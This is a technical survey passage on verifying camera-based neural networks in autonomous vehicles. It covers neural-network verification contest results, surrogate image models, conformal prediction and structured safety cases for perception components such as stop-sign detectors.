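In a contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 verifiers competed on 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them. It proved the required property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. Many of the problems concern small networks without cameras, so its results on a few of the image networks are more relevant here:

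| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The large classifier shows that size alone no longer rules out a proof, although some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The detector takes 52-by-52-pixel images and has a much smaller core than the original YOLO. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But that problem set mostly leaves out images with counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof.

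In the 45 traffic-sign problems, no verifier proved that a classifier's answer would stay the same under small changes to the image, and the winning verifier found a change that altered the answer in 36. Two of the three classifiers had scored above 95% on German signs, so high accuracy on ordinary images had not made them robust.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to prove robust, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the contest, trained for changes of up to $\epsilon = 2/255$, classified 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust on 66%. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, was correct on 57% and proved correct and robust on 35%.

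A verifier can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The contest organisers therefore include problems in which they have hidden counterexamples. The winner gave one wrong answer in the main track, and the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

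### The missing specification

A proof of local robustness shows that the network gives the same answer for $x_0$ and every nearly identical image, whether or not that answer is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in $x_0$, it also misses the pedestrian in all of those images.

The proof also covers only small changes to images that engineers already have. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that turning the camera slightly can change every pixel, and that an $\epsilon$ large enough to include that change would be too large for a useful proof. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems in one contest set that deals directly with camera movement, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

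Ideally, a developer would prove that the network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. But a verifier needs a formula for that set of images, and nobody has such a formula. The requirement is circular, as *CAMUS* (2019) explains, because anyone who could determine without mistakes how many pedestrians an image contains, and where they are, would already have solved the problem that the network is meant to solve.

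Some researchers use another trained network in place of the formula. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next, and trained an extra component to recognise the input condition they wanted to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes "specification networks", which regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply. Training them on different data from the network under test should reduce shared errors. But the resulting proof shows only that the two networks agree, a limit it shares with the theorem of Pham and colleagues.

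*VERIFAI* (2019) specifies the behaviour of the whole system instead of its perception. The requirement "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle" involves only distance and speed, so a formula can express it exactly. Proving it still requires knowing which images the camera could deliver at each distance and speed.

### A stand-in for the camera

A perception surrogate is a mathematical model that stands in for the real camera and scene during verification. It takes the state $s$, such as the distance to an obstacle, and other conditions $z$, such as the light, and produces an image $g(s,z)$. If $\pi$ is the perception network and controller together, and $F$ describes the physical motion, one step of the closed loop is

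$$s_{t+1} = F\big(s_t,\ \pi(g(s_t, z_t))\big).$$

A verifier can now analyse every part of this equation. Katz, Corso and colleagues applied the idea to a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained an image generator on 10,000 simulated views of a 200-metre stretch of runway, each shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a smaller network to imitate it and joined that network to the controller. The combined network had four inputs instead of 128 pixels: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

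The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell $c$, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause, which gave the set of cells the aircraft could reach next. Let $F(c) = 1$ if the aircraft might leave the runway after starting in $c$, and 0 if it can't. Cells off the runway have the value 1, and for all others

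$$F(c) = \max_{c' \text{ reachable from } c} F(c').$$

A cell gets the value 1 if even one of its successors is dangerous. Because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go, a 0 proves that the cell is safe, but a 1 means only that it may be unsafe. The aircraft provably stayed on the runway from any sideways starting position on it, as long as its initial heading error was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it also reached the area around the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

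Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer had steered this same controller off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028. The two results are compatible, because the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and the disturbed images were not among them. *Generate and Verify* (2020) states the same condition for its proofs, which establish correctness "modulo the learned decoder", its term for the image generator.

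Katz and colleagues checked how well their generator covered the training images by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest one the generator could produce. This check exposed a serious fault in another generator they had trained, which drew the gaps between the centreline dashes but not the dashes. A proof based on that generator would have left out much of the runway. The check can't detect conditions missing from the training images, such as other weather or times of day.

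### Proving that a car will brake in time

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, extended the method to an emergency-braking problem. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at up to 30 metres per second from up to 60 metres away. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a trained controller uses the estimate and the true speed to choose how hard to brake. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Their verifier could not decide 38% of the cells for a greyscale camera taking 20 images per second. They reported no results for a colour camera at the same rate.

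*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improved both the surrogate and the proof method. The earlier generators varied their images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof "for all values between −0.8 and 0.8" corresponds to no known range of real conditions. The 2026 paper's world model instead takes a physical quantity as its extra input. For the colour camera, it generates the scene from the distance and the sun's height, which can range from the horizon to directly overhead. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and uses mostly operations that verifiers already handle well.

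The verifier has to follow a set of possible states through time. With a step of 0.05 seconds, distance $d$, speed $v$ and a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1, the car moves according to

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

For example, a cell might cover distances from 12.0 to 12.6 metres and speeds from 9.0 to 9.3 metres per second. If the images the surrogate can produce there lead to braking commands between 0.5 and 0.7, then after one step the distance lies between 11.54 and 12.15 metres and the speed between 8.68 and 9.04 metres per second. Both ranges are wider than before, and the next step starts from them. After many steps, the ranges can become so wide that they include a collision even if no real path leads to one.

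Akinwande and colleagues therefore combined several kinds of analysis:

1. **Falsification** simulates thousands of random starts from each cell. If any of them ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. **Forward analysis** calculates the ranges step by step, as above. The cell is safe if the car has certainly stopped before the distance could reach zero. Where the ranges are too wide, the verifier tightens its bounds and splits the cell into smaller ones.
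3. **Symbolic analysis** treats several steps as one long calculation. This preserves the links between them that separate ranges lose, but it takes much more computation.
4. **Backward analysis** starts from a collision and works out which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward ranges at some moment include none of those states, the car can't crash.

The greyscale result uses the image generator of Cai and colleagues, and the colour result uses the new world model:

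| Cells decided by | Greyscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis (safe) | 2,208 | 305 |
| Forward analysis with tighter bounds and splitting (safe) | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis (safe) | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis (safe) | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Still open | 0 | 1,825 |

The method classified every cell in the greyscale problem, and 82% of those in the colour one, as safe or unsafe. In greyscale, the car provably stops in time from 65% of the cells and can crash from the other 35%. In colour, 47% of the cells are safe, 35% are unsafe and 18% are unresolved, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them.

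All but one of the 3,868 greyscale cells that the earlier verifier left unresolved turned out to be safe. The earlier bounds were too loose to show this.

Most of the unsafe cells are not evidence of a fault in perception either. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from a speed of $v$ metres per second it needs $v^2/15.86$ metres to stop. In nearly a third of the grid, the obstacle is closer than that, and no controller could avoid a crash.

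The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour problem would take about 3,600. To make the colour problem manageable, they also replaced the original perception network with a simpler one. In ten hours, the method verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with a network of the original type and size. The simpler network was less than half as accurate at estimating distance, so a developer may have to choose between a network that is easier to verify and one that is more accurate.

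### How far the proof applies to a real car

The proof covers the real system only to the extent that the surrogate's images match the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues measured this match on images they had kept out of training, using a scale where 1 means identical structure. The colour world model scored 0.823, the earlier colour generator 0.489, and the greyscale generator, which was used for the complete proof, 0.449. The greyscale generator reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost most of its structure, so the complete proof applies to a car that sees images quite unlike those from the camera.

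Even the better model's images differ considerably from the camera's, with a typical pixel error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 brightness levels out of 255. This difference would matter less if a verifier could prove that the controller tolerates such errors, but the contest's robustness proofs for small photographs cover changes of only one to eight levels. The comparison images also came from CARLA, a driving simulator, so the gap between simulation and reality is a further source of error.

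The surrogate contains only the variation its designers put in, which in the colour problem is the height of the sun. The verifier lets the sun jump anywhere in the sky between images, which is stricter than reality. But the proof does not cover fog, a dirty lens or a second vehicle.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* for removing such variation, because they say random inputs without physical meaning force the verifier to consider images the camera would never produce. Their model generates one image for each state, and they train it so that the controller reacts to that image as it would to the real one. The resulting bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generator with random inputs. In a standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a better way of splitting cells also cut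 the share of undecided starting states from 21.88% to 8.18%.

A surrogate that produces one image per state may well be better where the state determines the image almost completely, as in a simple simulated scene. On a road, the same distance to the same obstacle can produce very different images at noon and at dusk. The surrogate leaves that variation out of the proof, which is partly why its bounds are narrower. Training it to provoke the right reaction from the system makes it match the camera where it matters most, but only on average over the images the researchers sampled.

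### Error bounds from known geometry

When engineers know the exact shape of what the camera is looking at, they can calculate how it will appear in the image instead of learning this from data. Suppose a runway marking is 2 metres wide and the camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels. At distance $Z$ metres, the marking is $2000/Z$ pixels wide in the image, so a width of 50 pixels means the distance is 40 metres. If that measurement is off by at most one pixel, the distance must lie between 39.2 and 40.8 metres. At 200 metres the marking is 10 pixels wide, and the same one-pixel error allows any distance from 182 to 222 metres.

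In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use this principle to train networks that estimate a camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object, such as a traffic sign or runway marking. They derive the image model from the camera's specifications and the object's shape, so the model needs no training. The network trained with this model has a certified limit on its error, which also applies to images not used in training. They tested the network on real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness.

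The certificate holds only under conditions that engineers can state precisely. The object must be flat and fully visible, and the camera must be calibrated. The image must be black and white and differ from the calculated image by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Clearly different positions must also produce different images. A plain round sign, for example, looks the same however far the camera rolls, so no method could recover the roll angle. For scenes with other objects in view, the researchers add a certified detector that first finds the target.

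Estornell and colleagues use geometry to bound the behavior of the whole closed loop. They divide an image into parts that move separately, such as the two arms of a simulated robot. If an arm's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees, for example, they calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. They then combine the bounds for all the parts and pass them to the controller. These bounds enclose everything the camera could record, as long as the moving parts account for everything that changes in the scene. The researchers warn that methods based on learned image generators may miss some possible images. They demonstrate their own method on three simple simulated control problems.

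Certified geometry could establish the perceptual accuracy that some earlier proofs only assumed. For example, ViSafe's controller provably keeps drones apart if perception is accurate, and a certified error limit is a step toward showing that it is. But certified geometry works for objects with a published shape, and pedestrians, fallen branches and lost cargo have no standard outline.

### What AI-written proofs change

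Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest, is largely the work of AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

AI has therefore already reduced the work of building a competitive verifier. It could also help with purely mathematical problems, such as finding tighter bounds for the attention layers that slowed the braking proof. If verifiers had to output proofs that a small, trusted program could check, a regulator would not need to trust AI-written verifier code.

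None of this supplies the missing specification. An AI system can suggest a set of images and, once the set is defined, prove that a detector responds to every image in it. But it takes observations of real streets and cameras to find out whether the set includes every pedestrian the car will meet. A surrogate has to be checked against observations too, because a proof about the wrong images doesn't show how the detector will respond to the real ones.

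### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that measures how wrong a network was on cases with known answers and uses those errors to put a margin around the network's future estimates. It does not need a formula describing pedestrians or a model of the camera.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. Engineers collect $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training and for which they know the true distance. For each case they calculate a score, here the size of the error in metres, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, they take as their threshold the score at position

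$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and an error rate of 1%, $k = 1000 \times 0.99 = 990$, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 metres and the network estimates 20 metres, the interval runs from 18.2 to 21.8 metres. A controller that assumes the worst case, like that of Miao and colleagues, would use 18.2 metres.

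The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases, 1,000 in all, were equally likely to have come in any order, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 990th calibration score only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of at most 1%. The proof makes no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed, so it also holds for a poor network, though the interval will be wide.

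The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With one particular set of 999, the true error rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over conditions. If 5% of images come from night driving, the error could exceed the threshold in 15% of night images and 0.26% of the others, and the overall rate would still be 1%. Engineers can calibrate separately for different conditions, but each condition then needs enough calibration cases of its own. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines verification with bounds that depend on the system's state.

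For a moving vehicle, 1% per image is a high error rate. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the guarantee allows 360 errors an hour. These errors could also occur one after another as the car approaches a single obstacle.

Calibrating on whole encounters is more useful. If the score is the largest error during an encounter, 999 calibration encounters give a threshold that a new encounter has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. Guaranteeing a very low error rate still takes a lot of data. For an error rate of $\alpha$, a finite threshold requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases, which is 99 for 1% and 999,999 for one in a million.

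The assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases is also hard to satisfy in a closed loop. Suppose engineers calibrate the network on recordings of human drivers and then connect it to a controller that brakes later than they do. The car now spends more time close to other vehicles, where the network may make different errors. The calculation still produces an interval, but the 1% figure is no longer guaranteed. Any other distribution shift can have the same effect.

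Adaptive conformal prediction changes the threshold during use. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the error at step $t$ exceeded the threshold and 0 if it did not. The method updates the error rate it aims for by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next interval, while a run of correct intervals slowly narrows it. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even when conditions change. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines such intervals with a control barrier function, the kind of rule that ViSafe uses to keep its distance.

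A system can meet a long-run average and still make a fatal error before the interval has widened. The update also requires the system to find out soon afterwards whether it was wrong. It can check a prediction of where another car will be in one second by measuring the car's position a second later. Detecting a missed pedestrian is much harder because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes, a monitor in use has no access to the truth about whether an object is there.

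A controller that accounts for perception error can still do much better than one that ignores it. *VISION-SLS* (2026) tested this on a simulated quadrotor that flew through a cluttered space using images from its onboard camera. The controller calculated a tube around the planned path, wide enough to contain the effects of perception error and disturbances, and kept the whole tube clear of obstacles. It also chose paths that gave the camera more informative views, which made the tube narrower. In every trial, the quadrotor reached the goal without violating a constraint. A second controller also sought informative views but left no margin for error, and it succeeded in only 29.47% of trials. A third left a margin but did not seek informative views, and it succeeded in every trial with wider tubes. In this test, the margin for error seems to have mattered more to safety than the choice of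 views.

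## How is a safety case for a learned perception component built?

Tests, proofs and statistical bounds each support a limited claim and rest on assumptions that someone has to check. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already have standards or regulations that require safety cases.

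### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop". Evidence includes test results, proofs and records of reviews. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a statement taken as true in the argument, such as that the camera lens is clean. An assessor who rejects an assumption can reject the claim even if every test result is correct.

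Engineers often draw safety cases in goal structuring notation (GSN), a standard diagram format. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes give context, such as the operational design domain, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and a diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

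For a stop-sign detector, the top goal might be "the detector meets its safety requirements on British roads". A strategy could split it into one goal about missed signs and another about false detections, each with a test report beneath it. The diagram makes it easy to spot a goal that lacks evidence, but it doesn't show whether the engineers forgot a goal, such as one about whether the test images resemble British roads.

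To reduce that risk, engineers reuse patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous, so each pattern needs a description of when it applies.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known set of patterns for trained models is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It links each stage of developing a model to a part of the safety case:

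| Stage | What it produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the component and its surroundings, and its share of the system's safety requirements | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and a check of them | The model's requirements correctly express the component's safety requirements |
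| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The developers built the model in a suitable way, and it passes their own tests |
| 5. Verification | Results on independent data and, where possible, proofs | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in its development |
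| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the complete system |

The scoping claim is at the top of the diagram, and the other five stages support it. Developers usually go through the stages several times. For instance, if verification shows that the model fails in fog, they may go back to collect more data or tighten the requirements.

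AMLAS covers only the trained component. A safety case for the whole car must also cover its brakes, other software and traffic hazards. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend combining AMLAS with guidance on the complete system.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 ISO, the international standards body, published *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles usually known as ISO/PAS 8800. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that can be dangerous even when they work as designed. The following month BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). It builds part of a safety case for a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images. Hawkins also helped develop AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues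 use the same example.

The requirements become more technical at each step:

1. **Vehicle:** The car may miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. **Component:** The detector finds stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It reports a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
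3. **Model:** The mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90, and stays there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
4. **Data:** The images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
5. **Verification:** People who did not develop the model test it on separate data.

The example goes through the method only once, to illustrate it, so its numbers do not describe a finished product. Each step must still follow from the one before, and checking whether it does shows what a developer of a real car would have to add.

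### Does 95% of frames mean that the car stops?

Suppose the car is allowed to miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles and passes 200 in that distance. It can then miss at most one sign in 200. The detector has many chances to find each sign. At 30 miles per hour the car covers the last 80 metres in about 6 seconds, and a camera that takes 10 images a second records 60 frames in that time.

If the detector misses a sign in 5% of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the same sign in all 60 frames is about 1 in $10^{78}$. The probability that it misses the sign in at least half of them is below 1 in $10^{22}$.

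But suppose it finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame, perhaps because a branch covers part of the sign. It still meets the 95% requirement, but the car runs 10 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The requirement therefore allows anything from almost no risk to ten times the permitted risk, depending on how the misses cluster.

Paterson and colleagues apply the requirement to "any stop sign", which could mean that the detector has to reach 95% for each sign separately. On that reading, a detector that missed one sign in every image of it would break the requirement, but a score averaged over all images would not show this.

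The requirement also gives every frame the same weight. A car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 45 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, so only the 26 or so frames taken between 80 and 45 metres away come early enough for it to stop gently at the sign. At 60 miles per hour, a car that detected the sign at 80 metres would have to brake immediately and more than twice as hard.

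Hawkins does mention that engineers can work out how many detections of each sign the car needs. A requirement could state that number, for example that the detector must find the sign in at least 10 of those 26 frames for at least 199 out of 200 signs. By the rule of three, about 600 approaches to different signs without a failure would support this with 95% confidence, and a developer could realistically collect that many.

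*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) limits how long errors may last in a car that keeps itself in its lane. The estimated position in the lane may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, or about 1.4 seconds. Shahbeigi and colleagues treat repeatable failures separately. If the network always fails on a certain kind of road marking, the failure continues for as long as the marking does, however low the average error rate. They conclude that developers must remove such failures and, if validation reveals one, repeat the safety process.

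Even their careful derivation involves a lot of judgement. A calculation that accounted for errors persisting from frame to frame gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973, but they set the requirement at 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and test results. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors, so the safety case would need evidence that the other safeguards make up the difference.

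### Does a precision score capture the three requirements?

Mean average precision combines several kinds of error in one number. Engineers rank a detector's outputs by confidence, then accept progressively more of them and record the precision at each level of recall. They average those values to get the average precision for one type of object, then average over all types to get the mean average precision. An output counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, usually measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

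A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets any of the three component requirements:

- **Missed signs.** A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, never raises a false alarm and misses the sign completely in the other 10% has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although the component requirement is 95%.
- **False detections.** Take a test set with 1,000 images of stop signs and 100 images without any. If the detector finds every real sign but also reports a sign in 10 of the 100 empty images, its average precision is still above 0.95. Its false-detection rate is 10%, ten times the limit. On the road nearly all frames are empty, so these errors would be far more common than in the test.
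- **Position.** A sign 0.75 metres wide, seen from 80 metres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is about 9.4 pixels wide in the image. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and too high, the overlap is still 0.82, well above the common threshold of 0.5. But a system that judges distance by the size of the box would place the sign nearly 8 metres too close.

Hawkins writes that the developer must justify the figure of 0.90 and suggests how to do so for position. The developer would calculate distances from video images and show that an overlap too poor to meet the precision target also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the target is not needlessly strict. To show that it is strict enough for safety, the developer must show the converse, that any box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also fails the target.

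Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. A simple alternative for stop signs is to measure missed signs, false detections and position errors separately and compare each with its own limit.

### Can images from Germany support a claim about Britain?

The example's data came from German roads, about 52,000 images with 43 types of sign. Hawkins checks them against five data requirements:

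- **Similar images:** The images should resemble those from the car's own camera. The camera that took them was different, but it had the same resolution and comparable performance.
- **British signs:** Every sign in the images should exist on British roads. The developers removed the German signs that do not.
- **Accurate labels:** Each box should contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developers trained the people who drew the boxes and checked a random sample.
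- **Balance:** There should be equally many images of every sign in the British regulations. The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one type and used fewer images of speed limits.
- **Completeness:** The images should include every viable combination of the listed conditions. Images with heavy rain were too few, so the developers made more artificially.

Removing German signs from the dataset does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. British regulations define hundreds of signs, so a dataset with 43 types cannot contain equal numbers of each.

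The German images could give a fair idea of how often the detector misses a stop sign in Britain, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP, though British signs normally stand on the left of the road and German ones on the right. They could give a poor idea of how often it reports a stop sign that isn't there, because the surroundings differ. For example, post boxes are red in Britain but yellow in Germany. The developer could still train on German images and then verify the detector on a smaller set from British roads.

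The completeness requirement is harder to meet. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, combined with three each of light, obstruction and damage, give 1,728 combinations. The dataset averages about 1,200 images of each type of sign, or less than one per combination. Some combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, may never occur, but many others do.

Hawkins describes filling the gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, with random checks of the generated images. This works only as far as the artificial weather resembles real weather. If the same fog model also produced the verification images, a good result would show only that the detector handles that model's fog, so evidence about real fog would have to come from elsewhere.

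### What a haze level of 0.5 establishes

The developers in the example started from a network that had already worked in an automated truck, trained many versions of it, and chose one with a good balance between misses and false detections. Separate staff then prepared the verification data, with extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

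Fog was a particular concern because of the car's sensors. The stated aim was to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The verifiers used a method that combines tests with network verification, adding more and more artificial haze to the images. The chosen model kept a mean average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Paterson and colleagues call their version of this plot "illustrative" and add that 0.5 is good enough only if haze stays below that level in normal operation. Someone therefore has to translate the haze level into real fog. Suppose 0.5 means the sign has lost half its contrast. Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% is left. A sign 80 metres away would then lose half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres. In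 fog with a visibility of 100 metres, it would keep only 9% of its contrast.

On that reading, the result would support driving in light fog but not in thick fog. Hawkins notes that such a result may lead the developer to limit the system to fog below a certain level, which the car would then have to measure. The comparison with human drivers would need separate evidence, because the haze test compares the detector with a score of 0.90, not with people.

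Paterson and colleagues extend the example to deployment. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the network's parameters less precisely. This can change the network's outputs, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

### Linking detection errors to crashes

The weakest part of the stop-sign case is the step from the detector's performance to the car's safety. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *The missing link* (2021) that earlier safety cases had the same gap. Such a case might state how often a network recognises traffic lights and how often the car may crash, without showing how one affects the other.

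Their proposal, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills the gap with probabilities. It starts with the scenarios $S_i$ in which a wrong action would cause a crash. For each scenario, engineers work out which pattern of perception errors $M_i$ would lead to that action. If the scenarios do not overlap, then

$$P(\text{crash}) \le r + \sum_i P(\text{crash} \mid S_i, M_i)\;P(M_i \mid S_i)\;P(S_i),$$

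where $P(\text{crash})$ is the probability of a crash due to a perception error and $r$ covers the scenarios nobody has listed. One possible basis for $r$ is an American list of situations that lead to crashes. It accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, although automated cars may crash in other ways than people do.

Salay and colleagues analysed a scenario in which a car drives towards a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour. The car's lidar detector produces 10 frames a second, and its software stops tracking an object after nine missed frames in a row. Simulation showed that 0.48 seconds without braking, or five frames, could be enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses (9 + 5) during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

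They then measured how often the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead. Mean average precision, by contrast, counts errors on every object. Misjudging the stopped vehicle's position or speed could also interrupt the braking, but they chose to leave such errors out and assumed that the car perceives a detected vehicle correctly. To allow for small samples, they used an upper confidence limit on the miss rate in place of the measured rate:

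| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used in the calculation | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Largest assumed share of driving | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by their shares gives about 1 in 10,000 for each approach to a stopped vehicle. Salay and colleagues assumed one such approach every 500 metres and calculated a crash probability of at most $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

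That is the probability per frame, and the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it amounts to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, or 3,100 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash in 530,000 miles, according to the figures Kalra and Paddock used. The calculation is deliberately cautious about missed detections, so the true rate of crashes from them could be far lower, but the calculation would not support a claim that the car is as safe as a human driver.

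The breakdown also shows that more evidence would help in crowded scenes, which make up about 4% of driving but contribute almost 90% of the result. The detector did slightly better in these scenes than in ordinary ones, so their large contribution is due to the small sample of 67 frames. If further testing confirmed a miss rate of 5.2% everywhere, the same formula would give a probability more than 150 times lower.

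More frames would not fix the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is missed in every frame, the dangerous pattern occurs at least once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual vehicles. To use them, a developer would have to estimate how common unusual vehicles are, which means counting vehicles instead of frames.

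ISCaP also makes updates easier to assess. After engineers retrain the detector, they measure its miss rates again and recalculate the result. They can reuse the list of scenarios and dangerous patterns only if the rest of the car is unchanged. For example, a new tracker that drops objects after five missed frames would make a shorter run of misses dangerous.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

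Few developers publish a full safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built to try out AMLAS. They produced all 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS calls for, and also released the software and data.

SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its design domain is very small. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar finds an object less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector, a kind of runtime monitor, then rejects images that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

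The simulator had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues used three for training, two for internal tests and three for verification. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The verification set contained 208,884 images.

| Verification result | Network alone | With anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
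| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
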